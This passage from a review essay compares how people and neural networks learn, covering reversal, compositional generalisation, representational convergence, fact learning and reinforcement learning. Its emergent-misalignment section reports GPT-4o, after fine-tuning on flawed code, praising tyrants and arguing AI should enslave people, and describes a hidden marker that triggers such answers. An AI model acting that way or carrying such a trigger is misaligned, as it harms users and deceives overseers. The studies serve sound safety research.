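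The 72 human participants saw the eight learning items 20 times each, and 54 people learned them well enough to continue. Han and McClelland fine-tuned DeepSeek 67B Chat, Llama 3 70B Instruct and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct for 75 passes. All three models mastered every learning item but scored at chance on reversed statements, where people remained accurate. Across the whole test, people averaged 90% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 86% when it put Presley above Einstein. The fine-tuned models averaged 79% and 73%.

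Han and McClelland asked participants afterwards how they had done the task. Of the 54, 29 said they had kept a single ranking in mind during learning, and 37 said they were doing so by the test, although nobody had asked them to. These participants answered new questions faster and scored about ten percentage points higher than the others, who had remembered the statements separately. Self-reports can be unreliable, but the difference in response times supports them.

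The models did better with all the learning items in the prompt than after fine-tuning, but still did worse than people, even when they could reason before answering. When the prompt instead listed the five names in order, Llama 3.1 made no errors. So it could draw the conclusions from a ranking, but fine-tuning on the statements had not led it to build one.

All three models were available by July 2024, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the experiment can't show whether newer models still fail in this way. Getting a newer model to reverse a statement in its prompt wouldn't show this either, because the failure concerns what a model stores in its weights. People also had time to think about the statements between trials, so a closer comparison would let a model write down what follows from each statement and then train it on what it wrote.

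### Recombining what was learned

*Curriculum learning for human compositional generalization* (Dekker, Otto and Summerfield, 2022) studied whether people can combine two things they have learned separately. Participants moved a pirate to a hidden location in response to a coloured shape. In one version, colour and shape determined the row and the column. There were five colours and five shapes, and participants trained on nine of the 25 combinations before trying the other 16 without feedback. They went through this cycle 14 times.

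In one condition, the nine training locations formed one row and one column, so only one feature changed at a time. In another, they lay along the two diagonals, so colour and shape changed together. A second experiment always used a row and a column, and varied whether participants finished one before starting the other. Dekker and colleagues counted a learner as generalising if its later answers to the untrained combinations fitted the correct locations better than random placement did.

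| Training locations | People who generalised | Networks that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| One row and one column | 47 of 64 | 0 of 63 |
| Two diagonals | 21 of 61 | 24 of 61 |
| Row and column, one after the other | 47 of 58 | 1 of 58 |
| Row and column, shuffled | 36 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The choice of examples had opposite effects on people and networks. Putting the examples in separate blocks helped people but made no difference to the networks. In another version of the task, the features determined the direction and distance from the centre. People did better overall on that version, and the training had the same effects, but smaller ones.

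The networks may have failed partly because of how they moved the pirate. They could shift it across the screen or rotate and push it outwards, so several combinations of movements could fit one row and one column but give different results for the remaining locations. Dekker and colleagues made the networks more like people by adding Hebbian weights that switched ordinary connections on or off, restricting which features could affect which movements. The altered networks did better with a row and a column than with diagonals, and better with blocks than with shuffled examples. But with the row and column of the first experiment, their average score was still below the threshold for generalising.

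Most participants who arranged the coloured shapes by similarity beforehand put them in a grid, and these people did better when the hidden locations also formed a grid. Having a grid in mind therefore made a difference, but the choice and order of training examples still affected them in the same way.

### More regular languages

Regularity in the training material can help both people and networks. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) used ten small languages that groups of people had developed in earlier experiments, when they had to communicate about moving shapes. In the most regular languages, one part of a word stood for the shape and another for the direction, as in "fest-ii" and "fest-ui". In the least regular, the words for one shape moving in two directions might be "kuim" and "goom".

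The researchers compared adult learners with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model given the words in its prompt, and with 1,000 recurrent networks that started from random weights. When the language was more regular, all three named new scenes more systematically, and the recurrent networks agreed more with one another and with people. The recurrent networks eventually memorised even the irregular languages, so regularity helped them less with remembering words as training went on, though it helped them more with naming new scenes.

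This agreement across three such different learners is good evidence for the experience view, though two facts make it less surprising. The score for systematic naming measures whether similar scenes get similar words, and an irregular language has few such patterns to learn. The languages also came from groups of people, so human learners had already shaped the regularities that the networks later used.

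### A new verb in the passive

*Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (Wilson and Frank, 2026) reports an experiment in which the regularity of English helped language models less than it helped people. English speakers who hear "It blorked that" can conclude that "That was blorked by it" is possible, even if they don't know what blorking is. Wilson and Frank taught people and models which nouns could be the subject and object of "blorked", using only active sentences such as "The ___ has always blorked the ___". They then tested both on passive sentences, where the two kinds of noun swap positions.

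In the first experiment, the new verb's subjects were white things and its objects were red things, a pattern that fits no known English verb. People were about as accurate in the passive as in the active, and the statistical evidence favoured no difference by 16 to 1. BERT, GPT-2, GPT-BERT, Pythia, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, in versions with at most 2.8 billion parameters, all did worse in the passive. The second experiment used buildings and vehicles, which suit rare verbs such as "shelter", and the models again did worse in the passive. In the third, the sentences described people who "blorked" drinks, and the models succeeded when the new verb could take the meaning of a verb like "drink".

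Wilson and Frank conclude that the models' grammar remains tied to particular words and meanings in a way that people's does not. The reversal failure may also contribute, because fine-tuning always put white things before red ones and the correct passive puts the red ones first. To pass the test, a model therefore has to use a fact from its weights in a new order as well as handle the passive. These models are small, so the results don't show whether a much larger one would also need a familiar meaning.

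### The reply from earlier experience

A supporter of the experience view can object that the people and networks in these studies shared only the last hour of their training. The adults already had decades of experience, plus their ancestors' experience if evolution counts. If this objection is right, networks should become more like people when they get more of the right earlier experience.

Some evidence supports this. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) found a trend in larger models similar to the one in the networks that had practised on pictures of trees. In one task, 91 people learned over 120 trials to sort photographs by a property such as how metallic the object was, and no photograph appeared twice. For each of 86 pretrained networks, the researchers fitted a simple classifier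 to the network's representations of the same sequence of photographs and checked how well it predicted people's choices. Across this task and a similar one, networks trained on more images predicted people's choices better (a correlation of 0.52).

The best predictors were versions of CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. They had also been trained on some of the largest datasets, so Demircan and colleagues compared networks of equal size trained on the same 15 million images by different methods. Networks that learned to match captions were still better predictors than those that learned from altered copies of the pictures. The training method could explain this, but captions also contain information that the pictures lack, so the comparison didn't hold experience constant.

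The amount of earlier experience can't explain the reversal failure. The fine-tuned models had read far more text than any of the participants, including many sentences with "better" and "worse", yet they drew fewer conclusions from eight statements. People may have had a different kind of experience, for example one that taught them to organise new facts as they arrive, but someone would have to give a network such experience to show that this explains the difference.

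A fair comparison would also have to equalise what each learner can remember and rehearse during the experiment. People remember earlier trials and can rehearse them, whereas an ordinary network being fine-tuned keeps only the changes to its weights. A model with the earlier trials in its prompt has a perfect record of them, which people don't. Researchers could give both learners the same limited notes and the same opportunity to work on them between trials.

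People and networks should also be selected in the same way. Han and McClelland excluded a quarter of their human participants for not learning the statements, and Holton and colleagues excluded 112 of 417 recruits, partly for similar reasons, while the networks met the standard without exclusions. This compares successful people with typical networks, which makes sense for studying how learners use what they have learned but overstates how reliably people learn it.

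Adults bring earlier learning to any experiment, so people and networks can never start from exactly the same point. But researchers can vary a network's earlier training and its design separately, and see which brings it closer to people on the same final task. If suitable earlier training closed the gap in several different designs, that would support the experience view. A gap that closed only after a design change, such as adding Hebbian gating, would suggest that the difference comes from how the learner itself works.

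## Whether very large models outgrow the details of their data

Most of the evidence for the experience view comes from networks with at most a few hundred million weights, often trained on data the researchers designed. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights and learn from much of the public internet. At that scale, the peculiarities of any one dataset might average out and leave only the structure that all large datasets share. Since controlled rearing is impractical for the largest models, most evidence on this question is indirect.

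### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that the details of the data stop mattering in very large models. It proposes that as networks grow and train on more data and tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever the architecture, objective or kind of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. On this hypothesis, pictures and sentences are shadows of the same world, and a good enough learner will recover that world from either.

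A vision model and a language model can't process the same input, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the ten other captions that the language model represented most similarly. The score is the average overlap between the two sets:

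score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

with k = 10. If three of a lighthouse picture's ten neighbours are also neighbours of its caption, that pair scores 0.3. Two unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01.

Among 78 vision models with different designs and training data, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks represented pictures more similarly to one another than the weaker ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models, despite having trained only on text. But the highest score for this agreement was only 0.16, which means that fewer than two in ten of the items one model represented as most similar to a given item were also among the other model's closest matches. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference.

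"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better able to find the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. The first cause lies mostly in the data and the other two in the learner.

They also prove that convergence happens in an idealised world. There, certain networks that learn which observations occur close together in time end up with a similarity between any two observations equal, apart from a constant, to

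log( P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) )

This measures how much more often a and b occur together than they would by chance, much like the score that arranges the months in a circle. The proof assumes that every event has exactly one picture and one description, so both kinds of data have the same statistics. Real captions leave things out, and Huh and colleagues expect the missing information to limit how closely the representations can match.

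Experience could still be important even if models converged completely. Their convergence would show that the choice of dataset stops mattering once the dataset is large and varied enough, because any such dataset reflects the statistics of the world.

### Disputes over the similarity scores

The apparent convergence may partly come from how researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. For example, centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' entire tables of similarities between items, and its chance level rises with the number of units in a layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 48-layer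 networks allow 2,304, so the deeper pair has more chances of a high score.

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and recalculated the best match each time. They then rescaled the original score:

corrected score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

The threshold is a level that shuffled data rarely exceed. Scores below it count as zero, and scores above it are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to one another, but not on the overall arrangement or the distances.

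Even this agreement may be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbours may be the few other vehicles. In a larger collection, a vision model may find cars photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds captions about the same make. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million picture-caption pairs, and the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The larger size alone doesn't explain the drop, because two vision models or two language models still scored 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between vision and language remained stable when the neighbourhood always covered 1% of the collection.

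A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million items, so the two models share some fine structure, but they are far from having a common representation. Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. Agreement with vision models stopped rising as scores on reasoning tests improved, although the original trend partly continued when the language models were scored on measures closer to text prediction. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

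Two replies dispute where the agreement ends. One, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), argues that the important distinction is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. The paper links all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length. Better models shared more of these links, even after the correction, but the trend weakened as the test required the links' lengths to match more closely.

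Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the shared links in the pairs they studied joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The tree therefore adds little evidence of agreement on a larger scale. They also question the correction by Gröger and colleagues. For one family of language models, the correction turned a strong upward trend in CKA (0.68) into a strong downward one (−0.85), because the chance level of the best match grew faster than the match. When they chose the layers in advance, the correction did not reverse the trend. In their view, it is still unknown whether models converge in their overall arrangement.

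Shi and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that more data will always produce convergence. In a simple linear network that learns to reproduce its input, two training runs can end with different distances between items no matter how much data they have, because the starting weights determine those distances. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the difference. Saxe and colleagues similarly found that networks with large starting weights learn the same answers but represent the similarities between items differently. However, some of Shi and colleagues' tests on ordinary trained networks contradicted their predictions.

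### Whether the models had different experience

The hypothesis concerns models trained on different data, but large models' datasets differ less than their names suggest. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that developers collect much of their text and images from the same internet sources. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) states that completely independent training data are unattainable for models of this size, and that it is still an open question how much of the models' similarity comes from shared data and how much from the structure of the world.

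Large language models also share an architecture. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average similarity (CKA) of 0.612 after training and 0.864 before it, when the weights were still random. It attributes the remaining similarity to the shared architecture and statistics of language. The high score for untrained models may come partly from the inflation that Gröger and colleagues describe. Either way, similarity between trained models is weak evidence that they learned the same thing from different data. A direct test would be to train large models on text with as little overlap as possible and compare them with models trained on the same text.

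### How often a fact appears

Even if models converge on broad structure, they could still depend on how often a particular fact appears in their data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, studied this by training transformers on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer, and the wording varied between biographies. The test used new wordings, so a model couldn't succeed by memorising sentences.

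The models learned in three phases. First, they learned how common each answer was overall, for example what share of people were born in Shanghai. Their accuracy then plateaued at the level possible from these overall frequencies alone. Finally, they began to learn which attributes belonged to which person. The length of the plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.

The models were still learning during the plateau. To recall where someone works, a transformer has to combine the parts of the name, retrieve what it has stored about that person, and pass the relevant fact to the position where it answers. Attention handles the first and last steps, while the feed-forward layers between them store most of the facts. Until attention connects the answer to the name, errors in the answer hardly affect what the network stores about the person.

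Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model with attention patterns copied from another model. The new model had no plateau when the patterns came from after the other model's plateau. When they came from very early in the other model's training, the new model learned more slowly than it did with untrained patterns, because at that stage the other model attended to the type of question rather than the name.

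The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others. The researchers set the frequencies with a Zipf distribution, and the plateau was shortest at an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10,000 people and an exponent of 0.7, the most common person appears about 200 times as often as they would under equal frequencies, and the rarest about a third as often. A few common people are enough for the network to build its recall circuit, which then works for everyone else. But rare people take longer to learn, so equal frequencies are better once the circuit exists. Training on a small group first and on everyone later gave both advantages, and the models could recall more at the end.

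Adding facts later was much harder. As soon as the models had learned any facts about the people in their training data, they also gave confident wrong answers about people who were not in it. Fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged the models' recall of the old ones, and mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The attention patterns barely changed, so the damage was probably to the stored facts.

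Most of these models had only 44 million parameters, so the experiments don't show how the largest models learn. But the same three phases appeared at every size tested, and Zucchet and colleagues report that the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size. When a larger model is also trained on more text, each rare fact appears more often in its training data, and the effect of that repetition could look like an effect of size.

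### Probable and improbable answers

Frequency can also affect tasks where it ought to be irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. GPT-4 also did better when the task itself was more common. It was better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

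Training a model to predict text encourages this behaviour, because when a letter is uncertain, the more common word is usually the better guess. McCoy and colleagues predicted the pattern from the training objective before they ran the tests, so their results support this explanation more strongly than if they had fitted it afterwards.

In 2024 they repeated the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It did much better, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letters of words. But its accuracy at decoding messages still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable, and it needed less reasoning when the answer was probable. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are out of date. Even a model that decodes every message correctly could still need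 more reasoning when the answer is improbable.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

Large models can still be sensitive to the details of their data, as a few thousand unusual examples can change their behaviour on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. When they asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes praised tyrants, recommended dangerous acts or argued that AI should enslave people. On eight questions selected by the researchers, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, about 6% were.

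Fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause this change, since control models fine-tuned on secure code did not show it. Models trained on the same flawed code did not show it either when the requests asked for flawed code, for example to teach a class on security. The effect was much weaker when the training set had only 500 different examples, repeated to keep the amount of training equal. In another version, the flawed code followed only requests that contained a certain marker, and the model then gave hostile answers almost exclusively when the marker was present.

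One way to understand the result is that fine-tuning changes which kind of author the model imitates. Suppose a pretrained model treats a malicious assistant as a thousand times less likely than a helpful one, and a malicious assistant is a hundred times more likely to write a hidden flaw. Two examples of hidden flaws then make the malicious assistant ten times as likely as the helpful one. If the user had asked for the flaws, both assistants would supply them, so the examples wouldn't change the odds. This is only an analogy, since gradient descent doesn't calculate these odds, but it fits the results of the control experiments.

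In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this explanation inside GPT-4o. They broke the model's activity into many features and looked for those that fine-tuning had strengthened. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from villains and other immoral characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original model produced hostile answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples undid most of the change. The interventions show that the feature affects behaviour, but they don't identify which pretraining text created it.

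*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al., 2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that contained different amounts of discussion about how AI systems behave. Models trained on more text about badly behaved AI chose harmful actions more often, and those trained on more text about well-behaved AI chose them less often. Later training weakened these differences but did not remove them. This controlled-rearing experiment used much larger models than most of the earlier studies, though they were still far smaller than the largest models.

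The author explanation is incomplete, because a model could also learn to be malicious only when writing code. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues confined bad behaviour to medical advice by penalising changes in the model's other answers. But the general solution, behaving badly across subjects, fitted the training examples better for the same amount of change in the weights and was more robust to noise. On this evidence, the data allowed both solutions, and the learner's bias towards the more economical one determined which it learned.

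Probably no one could have predicted the result from the fine-tuning data alone. Betley and colleagues found it by accident, and other researchers they surveyed before publication found it highly surprising. Identical code had opposite effects depending on the request before it, so counting the kinds of answer in the dataset would not have been enough. A forecaster would also have needed to know what the model had already learned about people who hide flaws in code, and which of the possible solutions training would favour.

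### The order of pretraining

The effects of fine-tuning may also depend on the order in which a model learned things earlier. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two conflicting tasks. Each prompt gave four examples in which the answer was either the first or the last symbol of a short string, and the model had to work out which rule applied to a fifth. The balanced curriculum kept the two tasks equally common throughout, while the imbalanced one started with 90% of the data from one task and gradually lowered that share to 50%.

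All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to handle new strings, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one did. The researchers then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one task and keep doing the other. After the imbalanced curriculum, the networks refused only the intended task. After the balanced one, many also began to refuse the other task early in fine-tuning.

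The difference came from how the networks had organised the tasks. In the balanced networks, disabling attention in the second layer reduced accuracy on both tasks to about half. In the imbalanced networks, it reduced accuracy to 2% on one task and left the other at 99%. Learning one task first had apparently led these networks to develop a separate route for the second, so fine-tuning could change one route without disturbing the other.

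A second experiment used invented profiles that were supposed to follow rules, such as "anyone named Bob is a builder". In one curriculum, 40% of the profiles broke the rules throughout, while in the other the share rose from 5% to 80%, with about the same total number of rule-breaking profiles. After fine-tuning on correct profiles alone, networks from both curricula wrote almost entirely correct profiles when left to choose the content. But the order of training still had an effect. When a prompt specifically triggered a rule, the networks that had started with mostly correct profiles were less likely to break it.

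These results differ from those of Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, whose transformers lost their first strategy when trained on one kind of data and then the other. Here the change was gradual and neither task disappeared, which probably protected the earlier learning. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effects extend to larger models, which learn many tasks at once.

### Training on a model's own answers

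Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison between data and learner, because the model produces its own training examples. In a typical setup for mathematics, the model writes many solutions to each problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the solutions with correct answers more probable. Engineers still choose the problems and the reward. But only solutions that the model writes can be rewarded, and their distribution depends on what the model already tends to write and changes as it learns.

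Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training adds abilities or mainly makes existing ones more reliable. One test gives a model k attempts at a problem and counts it as solved if any attempt is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 10% chance of solving any given problem in one attempt, and reinforcement learning raises this to 90% on four-fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 72% of the problems and the original model solves 10%. With 64 attempts, the trained model solves 80% and the original model solves 99.9%.

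In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. The base models could already produce most of the trained models' successful solutions. Training a model on solutions written by a stronger model did let it solve new problems, so the limit seems to come from relying on its own output.

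Pretraining also affects which behaviours reinforcement learning strengthens. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text in different formats, such as ordinary sentences or computer code. Reinforcement learning quickly made one format dominate and suppressed the others. Models of different sizes could settle on different formats after the same pretraining, so the mixture alone did not determine which one dominated.

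There is also evidence that longer training can add to what a model can do. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. On some tasks, including certain logic puzzles, it succeeded where the original model had failed in every sampled attempt. A limited number of failures can't prove that the original model had no chance of success, but going from almost never succeeding to usually succeeding is a real gain for anyone who uses the model.

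*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) suggests why the results conflict. It used artificial reasoning problems, so the researchers knew exactly what each model's pretraining data contained. Reinforcement learning produced new abilities when the problems were slightly too hard for the pretrained model, but not when they were easy or far too hard. The gains held even when the models were allowed 128 attempts at each problem. The models could also apply a method to a largely unfamiliar kind of story, but only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of that kind.
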